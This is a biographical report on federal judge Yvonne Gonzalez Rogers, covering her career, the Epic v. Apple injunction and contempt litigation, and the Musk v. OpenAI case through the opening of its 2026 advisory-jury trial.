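# Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers: her career and her technology cases

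## Education, law practice and appointment as a judge

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, born in Houston in 1965, is a federal trial judge in Oakland, California. She has sat on the US District Court for the Northern District of California since November 2011 and has been its chief judge since July 1, 2026. She is best known for her technology cases. She decided Epic Games v. Apple, a dispute over App Store rules, and presided over Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. In August 2026 she opened the trial of 29 states' claims that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had harmed children.

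Much of that list is due to the court's location. The Northern District has courthouses in San Francisco, Oakland, San Jose and the far north of the state. It decides most of Silicon Valley's legal disputes, according to MLex (2026), a news service that covers litigation and regulation.

### How the court works

A district judge is a federal trial judge, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, who serves for life unless Congress impeaches and convicts. According to U.S. Courts' *Types of Federal Judges*, district judges handle cases from the first filings through sentencing, which includes supervising the case before trial, managing jury selection, ruling on evidence and instructing the jurors. Many civil suits end before trial because the parties settle or the judge grants summary judgment, a ruling on a claim or issue where no material fact is in real dispute. A judge can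 also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The losing side can appeal, usually to a panel of three circuit judges, who decide whether the trial judge applied the law correctly.

A jury often finds the facts in a trial, but in a bench trial the judge does. Where the law leaves the decision to the judge, she may also use an advisory jury, whose verdict she can adopt or reject. Epic v. Apple was a bench trial, and Gonzalez Rogers sat with advisory juries in the OpenAI and Meta trials, so the final decision at trial was hers in all three. A week before the Meta trial, she reminded the lawyers that she was "ultimately the factfinder here."

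She received these cases by assignment. Under the January 2018 text of the Northern District of California's *General Order No. 44*, an automated system assigns new cases "blindly and at random." Most go to a judge in the courthouse that serves the county where the dispute arose. Antitrust and intellectual property suits are assigned across the whole district, so a judge in Oakland can receive a dispute from San Jose. In multidistrict litigation (MDL), a national panel of judges sends many similar federal lawsuits to one judge for the work before trial. The panel assigned her the social media cases.

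Under the U.S. Code's *Chief judges; precedence of district judges* (2011), the post of chief judge goes, without a vote, to the active district judge with the oldest commission among those who are 64 or younger, have served at least a year and have not held the post before. The term lasts seven years but ends at age 70 unless no one else qualifies. The Daily Journal's *Gonzalez Rogers is named chief judge of Northern District* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers succeeded Richard Seeborg, who had been chief judge for five years. She was 61, young enough to serve the full term, which runs to 2033.

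The promotion to chief judge gives her little direct say over which judge hears which case, because a chief judge assigns cases only when the court's rules don't determine who gets them. It does bring a good deal of administrative work with the US Marshals, the bankruptcy court and the agency that manages federal buildings. David Levi, a former chief judge of the neighboring Eastern District, told MLex that the job also includes talking to aging colleagues about retirement and deciding whether a courthouse should have a Christmas display. He thinks the public side of the job has become more important in the past decade, because the chief judge has to explain to people what the courts are for.

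### Princeton, Texas and Cooley Godward

The fullest account of Gonzalez Rogers's early career is her sworn 2011 response to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Questionnaire for Judicial Nominees*, which is more reliable than later biographies where their dates differ. She majored in politics at Princeton, as Princeton Alumni Weekly noted, and graduated in 1987. That year she started law school at the University of Texas at Austin. She took 1988–89 off to work as a legal researcher at a firm in New Haven, Connecticut, though some biographies put that job before law school. She then returned to Texas for a year and spent her final year, 1990–91, at Berkeley, but received her law degree from Texas in 1991.

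Gonzalez Rogers spent the summer of 1990 at Cooley Godward, now Cooley LLP, and joined the firm after graduating. She worked in its San Francisco office, though profiles sometimes place her practice in Oakland, presumably because both her judgeships have been there. She was an associate until 1998, an equity partner from 1999 to 2001 and special counsel in 2002 and 2003. MLex reports that when she began, no major San Francisco firm had ever made a Hispanic woman a partner. She and Angela Padilla of Morrison & Foerster, elected in the same year, were the first to be promoted to partner from within their firms.

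By her own figures, 95% of her practice in those twelve years was in state courts and 5% in federal courts, and 99% of it was civil. She represented both plaintiffs and defendants in business and real estate disputes, mostly without a judge's intervention. She tried eight cases to verdict or judgment, about five of them before juries. Four of the eight were civil and four were criminal. The criminal cases probably all date from 1999, when she spent three months trying cases at the Alameda County District Attorney's Office and was in court every day.

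On the Senate form, nominees list their ten most significant matters. Seven of those Gonzalez Rogers listed had settled, and only one, America West Airlines v. Informix Software, was about software. The airline sued for breach of contract in an Arizona state court after Informix tried and failed to install a new reservation system. Gonzalez Rogers ran the airline's case day to day under a more senior lawyer. Informix filed five motions for summary adjudication, each an attempt to win part of the case without a trial, and she defeated four. The parties settled in 2000, the day before the trial was due to start.

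In Citizens for Covenant Compliance v. Anderson, Gonzalez Rogers was on the side of Cooley's client, Mr. Anderson, who wanted to make a small amount of wine at his home in Woodside, south of San Francisco, and to raise llamas. A neighbor, himself a lawyer, sued to stop him under the neighborhood's covenants, which are private restrictions on what owners may do with their land. Anderson argued that such restrictions bind an owner only if the deeds that transferred the property refer to them. He won on that argument at summary judgment and again in the Court of Appeal. In 1995 the California Supreme Court reversed, adopting a new rule and applying it retroactively. The case returned to the trial court but never went to trial.

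### The Alameda County bench

She left Cooley in 2003 and did public work for little or no pay over the next five years. She lived in Piedmont, a small city next to Oakland, and co-chaired a campaign for a school tax there. From 2005 to 2007 she served on the Alameda County civil grand jury for $15 a day.

A civil grand jury in California investigates complaints about local government by reading county records and questioning officials, and publishes its findings. It does not charge anyone with a crime. Gonzalez Rogers chaired the education committee in her first year on the jury. For 2006–07 the county's presiding judge, George Hernandez, appointed her foreperson, in charge of all the investigations. The two she considered most important dealt with the county hospital system and the county office of education, especially its schooling of young people in the juvenile justice system. She told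 the Senate Judiciary Committee that as a litigator she had taken a more active role than forepersons traditionally do.

In 2007 and 2008 she also sat as a temporary judge, without pay, on the Alameda County Superior Court, a state trial court. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican, appointed Gonzalez Rogers, a Democrat, to a permanent seat there on July 25, 2008. She kept the seat in November 2010, when no one ran against her.

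She heard mostly criminal cases in her first two years, then moved in September 2010 to a civil assignment with about 550 cases. By spring 2011, about 40 of her cases had gone to verdict or judgment. Some 70% were criminal, and juries heard 80% of them. In one drunk-driving case with injuries, she heard substantial evidence of mental illness and imposed a four-year prison term, but suspended it on condition that the defendant complete a year in county jail and three years in residential treatment. In a civil case over a death and injuries at a high school party, she granted summary judgment to the student host and her parents because they could not reasonably have foreseen the crime.

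She reported no reversals and no criticism from a higher court. That counts only a little in her favor, because she had been a judge for less than three years, had published no opinions, and had presided mainly over jury trials, in which a judge makes many decisions aloud and writes few of them down. Her federal record is far larger, and appeals courts have reviewed it much more closely.

### The federal appointment

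Presidents usually rely on a state's senators to find candidates for district judgeships. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California used her own advisory committees, and Gonzalez Rogers applied to the one for the Northern District in the fall of 2010. The committee interviewed her on November 8 and called lawyers who had appeared before her, including some she had not offered as references. She met David Casey Jr., who chaired Feinstein's statewide committee, on November 17, and met Feinstein on January 28, 2011. She was in contact with the Justice Department from February 4, and lawyers from the department and the White House interviewed her in Washington on March 7.

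President Barack Obama nominated her on May 4, 2011, to the seat previously held by Vaughn Walker, the judge who struck down Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage.

At the hearing on July 13, Feinstein called her "an American success story." Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator from Utah, questioned her about an article on redistricting and Latino political power that she had published in a Berkeley law journal in 1992. In it, she had written of power that "It has got to be taken." Hatch asked whether it was a judge's job to empower particular groups. "Judges must, Senator, decide cases objectively on the law," she answered, and said the article was about political participation, which she thought important for all citizens. The article lost her few votes, if any, and the Senate confirmed her on November 15 by 89 to 6. She received her commission, the document that formally appoints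 a judge, on November 21 and took the oath a week later.

Gonzalez Rogers went directly from the state court to the district court. Her official service record, the Federal Judicial Center's *Rogers, Yvonne Gonzalez*, lists no post as a US magistrate judge, though the mistaken claim that she held one persists. The mistake may come from Courthouse News' *Judge Gonzalez Rogers Joins Oakland Court*, which also announced that the court had selected Kandis Westmore as a magistrate judge. A court's district judges appoint magistrate judges for renewable eight-year terms to handle warrants, early hearings in criminal cases and much pretrial work, along with civil trials where all parties consent.

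The nomination also required her to list her likely conflicts of interest, which mattered for a judge who would hear Silicon Valley lawsuits. As a former Cooley partner, she held stakes worth a total of $81,508 in two venture capital funds. She had no part in managing them, but the federal rule on financial interests has no exception for small holdings, so she expected to have to sell. Her husband, Matt Rogers, was a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, and she wrote that she would likely have to step aside from cases involving McKinsey, his main clients or certain federal energy funding. As an adviser to the energy secretary in 2009 and 2010, he had overseen $32.7 billion in grant and contract authority and $136 billion in loan guarantees. She also listed the charities the couple supported and fewer than five lawyers who were close friends of the family.

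Gonzalez Rogers called her conflicts of interest "minimal and manageable." She planned to review the cases she inherited as soon as she arrived, check each new case as it came in, and consult the judiciary's conduct committee. She had already recused herself in January 2011 from a suit over a lawyer's fees because the defendant was the court on which she then sat.

Sources differ on how they describe Gonzalez Rogers as a first. MLex calls her the first Latina judge in the Northern District. The Association of Business Trial Lawyers' *Brief Biography* calls her the first Latina district judge there, and the Stanford Law School's *Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers* profile calls her the first woman of Mexican-American heritage "to occupy that seat." All three descriptions can be true. "First Latina district judge of the Northern District" is the safest wording, because "judge" alone would include magistrate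 and bankruptcy judges, and "that seat" might mean only the one Walker left. None of the three sources cites a record for its claim.

Sources also give different dates for her election to the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes restatements of the law, which American courts often follow. Some biographies say she joined in 1990, when she was still a law student, and entered its governing Council in 2009. In her Senate answers, she gave 2011 as the start of her Council seat. The institute's profile, *The Hon. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers*, gives October 2000 for membership and May 2010 for the Council. This report uses the institute's dates because it ran both elections and the trial lawyers' association also gives 2010 for the Council election.

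### In the courtroom

Gonzalez Rogers is hard on lawyers who come unprepared or try to talk over her. District Judge James Donato, who practiced with her at Cooley in the 1990s and now sits on the same court, told MLex that she can tell when someone is "all hat and no cattle." He said that as young associates they used to complain about judges "who did not know how to run a courtroom." Her own standing orders, on the Northern District of California's website, specify three-hole punching in the left margin and tabs between exhibits (never at the bottom), and her trial days start at 8 a.m. On the first morning of the OpenAI trial, she called Musk up from the audience and got him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to agree to stop sniping at each other online. Levi, who worked with her for years at the American Law Institute, says he has relied on her judgment. Donato is a close friend,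 though, and Levi is an admirer. MLex found that her manner is not always popular with lawyers, but that they rarely discuss it unless they have been drinking. On the day Musk lost the case, he called her "the terrible activist Oakland judge" in a post he later deleted.

Most of her cases do not involve technology. The case she mentions most from the bench may be a 2023 class action over the federal women's prison in Dublin, east of Oakland, where the plaintiffs alleged that officials had sexually abused prisoners, retaliated against those who complained and covered up the abuse. She visited the prison unannounced, stayed nine hours and interviewed more than 100 inmates. She called it a "dysfunctional mess" and appointed a special master, an independent overseer, the first for a federal prison. The government has since closed the prison. MLex reported in August 2026 that she had continued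 to monitor the women's treatment in the prisons they were moved to, and had approved a consent decree, a settlement she can enforce as a court order, with monitoring and protections for them. The other prominent case is the corruption prosecution of Sheng Thao, a former mayor of Oakland. KTVU's *Jury begins deliberations in ex-Oakland Mayor Sheng Thao's corruption trial* (2026) reported that jurors began deliberating on December 3, 2026, after final arguments that morning. KQED's *Jury Begins Deliberations in Sheng Thao’s Bribery Case* (2026) reported that the defense has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that a key witness lied on the stand and prosecutors failed to correct him.

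## The Apple cases: ruling, injunction and contempt

Before Epic sued, Gonzalez Rogers had handled two antitrust class actions against Apple. In the first, iPhone owners claimed that Apple monopolized the sale of apps and that its 30% commission raised the prices they paid. She dismissed the suit in December 2013 under the rule from Illinois Brick, a 1977 Supreme Court case, that only direct purchasers can sue for damages under federal antitrust law. The rule spares courts from tracing an overcharge through a chain of resellers and spares defendants from paying for it twice. She reasoned that developers bore the commission and passed it on to consumers, which made the consumers indirect purchasers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed in 2017 because Apple itself distributes the apps to consumers. In Apple v. Pepper (2019), the Supreme Court agreed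 by five votes to four that iPhone owners buy apps directly from Apple. The four dissenters reasoned much as she had. The case went back to her, and in February 2024 she certified a class of consumers. She decertified it in October 2025, finding that the plaintiffs' expert had no reliable way to show which account holders the commission had harmed.

The other suit went to trial in Oakland in December 2014. iPod buyers claimed that a 2006 iTunes update had blocked songs from rival music stores, which locked customers in and let Apple charge more for iPods. They sought about $350 million, which antitrust law would have tripled. During the trial, the last named plaintiff turned out not to have bought an iPod covered by the claims. Apple wanted the case dismissed, but Gonzalez Rogers removed the plaintiff and let the lawyers find a replacement. After a few hours, the jury found that the update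 was a genuine product improvement, which under the judge's instructions decided the case for Apple.

### Fortnite and Unreal Engine

Epic Games makes Fortnite and Unreal Engine, software that other studios use to build their games. On August 13, 2020, Epic switched on a hidden feature in the iPhone version of Fortnite that let players buy in-game currency directly from Epic at a 20% discount. This bypassed Apple's commission and broke Epic's contract with Apple. Apple removed the game within hours, and Epic, which had planned all this for months, sued the same day. Apple then announced it would close Epic's developer accounts by August 28, which would have cut Unreal Engine off from the tools it needed to work on Apple devices.

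Epic asked for an emergency order covering both Fortnite and Unreal Engine, and on August 24 Gonzalez Rogers granted it only for Unreal Engine. A party seeking such an order has to show harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. Epic could have got Fortnite back by removing the payment option and suing anyway, so she left the game off the App Store and wrote that the predicament "appears of its own making." She protected the Unreal Engine accounts because closing them would have hurt studios that had no part in the dispute, and she wrote that Apple "has chosen to act severely." In October she issued a preliminary injunction, which applies only until the case is decided, and again protected Unreal Engine but not Fortnite.

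She at first leaned toward a jury, saying she wanted to know what "real people think" about the security questions. Both companies preferred a judge, so she held a three-week bench trial in May 2021.

### The 2021 decision

On September 10, 2021, she ruled for Apple on nine of Epic's ten claims. The ruling depended heavily on how she defined the market, since the definition affects how large a company's share looks. Epic proposed app distribution on Apple's devices, where Apple had no competitor, while Apple proposed all video games, including those on consoles and PCs. She rejected both and chose digital mobile gaming transactions, because mobile games have different players and usually make money differently. Most are free to download and sell extras. Apple's main rival in that market was Google. She wrote that "success is not illegal" and concluded that Epic had not proved a monopoly,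 although Apple had a share of over 55% and very high profit margins.

Epic's federal claims about Apple's contracts also failed. Courts judge most such restrictions by the "rule of reason," which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. Gonzalez Rogers found real harm, since the 30% rate gave Apple margins above what competition would allow and Apple had never tied it to the value of its intellectual property. But she accepted that the closed store helped with security and gave Apple a way to collect payment for its technology. She also found that Epic had not shown a workable alternative less harmful to competition.

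Gonzalez Rogers ruled against Apple on its anti-steering rules, which barred developers from pointing customers to payment options outside the App Store. Her reasoning appears in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026), a set of the main rulings that it filed at the Supreme Court. California's Unfair Competition Law covers more conduct than federal antitrust law. A practice can be unfair under one test if it threatens an "incipient" antitrust violation or offends the policy behind the antitrust laws, and under another if its harm to consumers outweighs its usefulness. She found that the anti-steering rules failed both tests because they kept users from learning that the same item might cost less elsewhere.

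Apple relied on a 2018 Supreme Court decision that let American Express stop shops from steering customers toward other cards. Gonzalez Rogers thought the comparison failed because shoppers already know that Visa exists, while Apple was preventing users from finding out that they had a choice.

Her one-page injunction ordered Apple not to prohibit developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that direct customers to other ways to pay, or from contacting customers who had voluntarily given their details through an app. It covered every developer on the US App Store and did not mention commissions.

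Epic had admitted breaking its developer contract, so she ordered it to pay Apple about $3.6 million, 30% of what it had collected through the hidden feature. She also let Apple keep Epic out of the store. She refused to make Epic pay Apple's legal fees, but the Ninth Circuit reversed her on that in 2023, and Apple asked for about $73 million. In April 2025 she denied Apple's motion for judgment on the fees but left Apple free to try again.

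Thirty-four states and the District of Columbia supported Epic's appeal, arguing that Apple held a monopoly. The US Justice Department took neither side but told the Ninth Circuit that Gonzalez Rogers had read the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, too narrowly. It objected, among other things, to her view that Apple's developer agreement fell outside the part of the Act that covers contracts because developers had to accept it as written. Apple also challenged the decision, arguing that conduct that does not violate federal antitrust law should not be unfair under state law.

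In April 2023 the Ninth Circuit upheld nearly all of the result. It agreed with the Justice Department about the developer agreement and found other legal errors in her antitrust analysis, but called them harmless because Epic's proof would have fallen short anyway. One of the three judges, Sidney Thomas, would have sent the antitrust claims back to her. The panel rejected Apple's argument about state law, reasoning that Epic's failure to prove its federal claims did not make Apple's conduct lawful for every other purpose. It also found that protecting all developers, not only Epic, was justified because Epic runs its own game store, with a 12% commission, and would gain customers if other developers could tell their users about lower prices.

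### A 27% commission

The injunction took effect on January 17, 2024, the day after the Supreme Court declined to hear either company's appeal. Apple had new rules ready that let developers include a link to their own website but charged them 27% of whatever a customer bought there within seven days of tapping it. Apple had previously charged nothing on purchases made outside its platform.

The three-percentage-point difference between 30% and 27% was supposed to reflect the cost of processing payments, which Apple covers when a customer pays inside an app. Developers who process their own payments generally pay more than 3%, as the dating company Bumble had told Apple in May 2023. The table breaks down a $10 purchase, using an illustrative processing cost of 5%.

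| How the customer pays $10 | Apple takes | Processing costs | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the app, at 30% | $3.00 | Included | $7.00 |
| Through a link, January 2024 terms | $2.70 | $0.50 | $6.80 |
| Through a link, with no commission | $0 | $0.50 | $9.50 |

Under Apple's terms, the developer lost 20 cents by using the link, and it still had to give customers a reason to leave the app. If it had cut the price to $9, it would have kept $6.12. At the original price, it would have broken even if processing had cost exactly 3%.

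Apple argued that the effective rate was lower than the stated rate because many purchases would fall outside the seven-day window, and an Apple executive testified that it was around 18%. Gonzalez Rogers later found no evidence that Apple had relied on that figure when it set the commission.

The links were also hard to use. A developer could show a link only once in an app, away from the pages where customers normally buy things. It had to use one of five fixed wordings, could not have a visible button around it, and could not log the customer in. Anyone who tapped it got a full-page warning that Apple could not vouch for the privacy or security of web purchases.

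### The contempt order

Epic asked Gonzalez Rogers in March 2024 to enforce the injunction. She heard six days of testimony that May and came to suspect that Apple's witnesses were giving reasons the company had put together for the litigation. She ordered Apple to hand over all its documents on how it made the decision. Apple claimed that more than a third of the relevant documents were privileged as confidential legal communications, but later withdrew about 42% of those claims. She concluded that "delay equaled profits." The hearing resumed for three days in February 2025, this time with the internal documents.

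They showed that in May 2023 Apple's staff had compared two plans. One had no commission but restricted the links. The other charged a 27% commission and lifted most of the restrictions. Staff estimated that the first could cost Apple hundreds of millions of dollars or billions, and the second only tens of millions. Apple then combined the 27% commission with the first plan's restrictions. It had also modeled "breakage," the share of customers who give up partway through a purchase, and worked out how much of it would make links unprofitable for developers. Staff working on the warning screen chose the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary."

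Apple executive Phil Schiller, who had sat through the whole 2021 trial, argued against charging the commission. Luca Maestri, the chief financial officer, wanted to set it at 27%. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Tim Cook, then the chief executive, "chose poorly" when he broke the tie in Maestri's favor at a meeting on July 5, 2023.

That date also contradicted the testimony of Alex Roman, an Apple vice president of finance, that the company did not settle on a fee until January 2024. Gonzalez Rogers found that he "outright lied under oath." Apple had also cited a consultants' report to justify the commission, but the report was dated January 2024, six months after Apple had chosen the fee, and she called Apple's reliance on it a sham.

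At least one document gave Apple some support. Notes from a meeting three days after the 2021 injunction include the line "Commission is ok under YGR," using the judge's initials, but also the question of whether charging one was "fine to do." Gonzalez Rogers took the notes as proof that Apple had known from the start that the commission mattered to compliance. They also suggest that at least some of Apple's staff believed a commission was allowed. That belief helps Apple defend charging a commission at all, but does much less to explain why it chose a rate that it expected few developers to accept.

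On April 30, 2025, she held Apple in civil contempt, a finding that a party has disobeyed a court order, with measures to compel obedience or compensate for the breach. "This is an injunction, not a negotiation," she wrote. With immediate effect, she barred Apple from

- charging any commission or fee on purchases made outside an app, or tracking them
- restricting the style, wording, number or placement of links
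- restricting buttons and other calls to action in the same way
- excluding particular categories of apps or developers from using links
- showing customers anything beyond a neutral message that they were leaving for another site
- blocking links that take a logged-in customer straight to a product.

She also referred Apple and Roman to the US Attorney in San Francisco to decide whether to pursue criminal contempt. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, so the accused gets the protections of a criminal case.

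Epic resubmitted Fortnite in May 2025, and Apple held off approving it. Epic went back to Gonzalez Rogers, who told Apple to respond, and Apple approved the game. It returned to US iPhones on May 20, almost five years after its removal.

### Could she ban every commission?

The Ninth Circuit refused to suspend the order while Apple appealed. On December 11, 2025, a three-judge panel unanimously upheld the contempt finding but ruled that Gonzalez Rogers had gone too far in banning all commissions.

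Apple's main defense was that the court had never told it not to charge a commission on purchases made through links. Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its later request for Supreme Court review, describes the injunction as a 75-word order that closely tracks the wording of the old anti-steering rule. Apple also pointed to a passage in the 2021 decision that seemed to accept its right to a commission even when developers didn't use its payment system. The judges answered that the passage was about purchases inside apps. They also noted that "prohibit," the word used in the injunction, can mean "severely hinder," and that Apple had set a fee at which no rational developer would use a link. They compared the fee to the tax in the 1819 case over Maryland's attempt to tax the Bank of the United States, which produced the line "the power to tax involves the power to destroy."

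They also relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit case that allows contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction. They reasoned that without such a rule, a company could keep inventing evasions and wait each time for a new order.

The total ban on commissions failed for a different reason. A civil contempt sanction has to compensate the other side or push the offender to comply, and the offender must be able to end it by complying. This ban was permanent, so Apple could not have charged even a reasonable fee, which made the ban look more like a criminal punishment. The 2021 injunction also addressed what customers could find out, which a modest commission doesn't limit. Gonzalez Rogers had reasoned that Apple forfeited its chance to justify a fee by inventing its justification afterward. The appeals court thought she could have banned commissions until Apple proposed a reasonable one and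 she approved it.

That is more or less what the appeals court told her to do next. Under the opinion in Apple's appendix, Apple can charge nothing on linked purchases until she approves a fee. The judges suggested basing it on the costs Apple genuinely needs to incur to handle the links, plus some payment for intellectual property used directly in those purchases. In one passage they say Apple might charge a reasonable fee "to ensure security and privacy for users", but a few pages later they recommend that it get no commission for security and privacy features. Gonzalez Rogers will have to work out how to reconcile the two passages.

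The appeals judges left most of Gonzalez Rogers's other restrictions in place. Apple may stop developers from making their links more prominent than its own payment option, but it must allow them equal prominence. The judges sent back the question of excluded developers because she had found that excluding them did not violate the injunction. They rejected Apple's claims that the order took its property and violated its right to free speech. They also refused its request for a different judge, because its complaint was essentially that she had ruled against it.

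### The Supreme Court

The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in March 2026. On April 28 the three-judge panel let its ruling take effect, partly because it saw no reasonable probability that four Supreme Court justices, the number needed, would vote to hear the case. Justice Elena Kagan denied Apple's request for a stay on May 6. But on June 30 the Court agreed to hear the appeal, as iClarified's *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026) reported. It limited its review to one legal question about contempt and left out Apple's other challenge, that the order should protect only Epic and not millions of other developers.

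Apple says that other appeals courts allow contempt only where an order "clearly and unambiguously" forbids the exact conduct, because a party needs fair notice before a court penalizes it. Epic had argued that the dispute made little practical difference, since Gonzalez Rogers could have changed the injunction to cover future commissions. Apple (2026) replied that contempt is a serious sanction in itself and that Epic had spent years trying to obtain it. Some enforcers who had thought her 2021 decision too lenient want the contempt ruling to stand. In late November, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reported that a coalition led by Utah had urged the justices to uphold it, as had Spotify and Microsoft.

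Meanwhile, the companies still disputed whether work on the fee should go ahead. The district court refused to pause the case for the Supreme Court, and the justices then issued a brief stay, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court*. AppleInsider's *Supreme Court won't hear Apple & Epic's case until January 2027* (2026) reported in early November that the lower-court disputes were continuing. The Supreme Court (2026) has scheduled the argument for January 11, 2027.

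A Supreme Court win might not fully clear Apple. The Ninth Circuit found that two of the link restrictions, the missing buttons and the five fixed wordings, broke the letter of the injunction, not just its spirit. The contempt finding on Apple's commission is harder for Epic to defend, because the injunction never mentioned a commission. Even if the justices throw out that part, Gonzalez Rogers could still consider limiting commissions by modifying the injunction, an option the Ninth Circuit listed.

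## Musk v. OpenAI: an advisory jury and a missed deadline

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop artificial intelligence for the public's benefit. OpenAI stated in its incorporation papers that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person." Musk gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, a third of which paid for office space. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more money than donors would give. They could not agree on how to raise it or who would be in charge, and Musk left the board in February 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and moved its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Microsoft later invested $13 billion.

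Musk sued in federal court on August 5, 2024, in a case also called Musk v. Altman. His central claim was a charitable trust claim, which alleges that money given for a stated charitable purpose was used for something else. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time of the trial, he was asking the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. OpenAI (2025) said that Musk had wanted to merge it into Tesla, had left when he couldn't take control, and was now trying to slow down a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

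### The refusal to stop the conversion

By November 2024 the complaint had grown to 26 claims. Musk and his co-plaintiffs, xAI and former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis, asked Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction on four points. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win the case, that without an injunction it will suffer harm no later judgment can repair, that fairness between the two sides favors an injunction, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. In the Ninth Circuit a strong showing on one of these requirements can make up for a weaker showing on another, but the plaintiff always needs at least a fair chance of winning.

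At a hearing in February 2025, she asked why Musk would have given OpenAI $45 million, the figure used at the time, without a written contract. His lawyer said Musk and Altman had been close and their emails and texts made the terms clear. She replied that it was "a lot of money to do on a handshake," according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*.

She refused all four requests on March 4 in the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Three of the requests were weak. The allegation that OpenAI had told investors not to fund its rivals rested mostly on news articles, and xAI had raised over $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. Two people with ties to Microsoft had given up their seats at OpenAI months before Musk complained about them. Neither Musk nor Zilis belonged to any of the groups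 that California law allows to sue over self-dealing at a nonprofit.

On the remaining request, to stop OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's chance of winning "a toss-up." She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive," but no gift agreement set out any conditions, and OpenAI had evidence that Musk had himself considered making it a for-profit. She largely agreed with him on the rest of the test for an injunction. If a trust existed, both fairness and the public interest would favor one, and she accepted that using the public's money, in the form of tax deductions, to fund such a conversion does irreparable harm.

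She did not decide whether a trust existed. She offered a trial on that question in the fall of 2025, with the other claims on hold, because the full case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028. The trial took place about half a year later than she had offered. OpenAI was free to restructure in the meantime, and in October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated mission against its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit controls the company but owns only about a quarter of it, according to figures in the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

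### Which claims survived

On May 1, 2025, the day after she held Apple in contempt, Gonzalez Rogers ruled on OpenAI's and Microsoft's motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), she rejected Musk's argument that a series of emails formed an express contract, but let him argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied one. His false advertising claim under California law failed because he had helped write the public statements he said had misled him. The racketeering claims also failed, because developing technology and setting up subsidiaries are not racketeering.

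Gonzalez Rogers kept the charitable trust claim, two fraud claims and a claim for unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit unfairly at someone else's expense. She also kept the claims that Microsoft had interfered with Musk's contract, profited unjustly and helped OpenAI breach its duties to him. The antitrust claims and OpenAI's later counterclaims against Musk were left for a second phase.

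OpenAI had already raised the argument that would eventually win it the case. It said the three-year deadline for a fraud claim had passed because Altman had emailed Musk about the first for-profit entity in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the email did not concern the nonprofit parent, which was the subject of the alleged promises, and that she couldn't decide from the record she had whether the deadline had passed.

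OpenAI and Microsoft tried again in January 2026 with motions for summary judgment. She said there was evidence suggesting that OpenAI's leaders had assured Musk it would keep its nonprofit structure, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI will face a jury in March* (2026). Her written ruling denying OpenAI's motion followed on January 15, published by FindLaw as the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). A judge deciding such a motion has to read the evidence in favor of the side that opposes it, so a denial means only that a reasonable jury could find for either side.

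Some of the evidence was awkward for OpenAI. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding it unless the others committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman wrote back that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November Greg Brockman, another founder and now OpenAI's president, wrote in his private notes about switching to a "b-corp," a type of for-profit company: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as a sign that Brockman meant to deceive Musk.

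She did decide one important legal question, whether a donor can sue to enforce a charitable trust. Traditionally, only the state attorney general could do so, partly to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue, especially as he had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, whose managers legally own the money once the donor has paid it in. She ruled for Musk on both points. In 2005, a California appeals court had let a donor sue UCLA's foundation over an endowed chair, and the current Restatement of Trusts also allows donors to sue. (She has served on the Council of the American Law Institute, which publishes the restatement.) She described her position as following "the modern trend." OpenAI could ask an appeals court to reject that position, which would give the court another reason to uphold OpenAI's win.

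She left the main factual disputes for trial. One was whether Musk had given on the condition that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source, or had given to its general purposes, which would not create a trust. Another was when he learned, or should have learned, what OpenAI was doing. She kept only one claim against Microsoft, that it had knowingly helped with the breach. The evidence for that claim included a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

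### Nine jurors with no power to decide

The trial opened with jury selection on April 27, 2026. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* lists three remaining claims: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and Microsoft's alleged help with the breach. The fraud claims that had survived in January were no longer among them.

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in federal civil cases of the kind that England's common-law courts used to hear, mostly suits for damages. Separate courts of equity, which had no juries, dealt with trusts and could order people to give up wrongful profits. Musk's remaining claims mostly resembled equity cases, which is probably why Gonzalez Rogers had the authority to decide them. Under Rule 39(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge in such a case may use an advisory jury, whether or not the parties ask for one.

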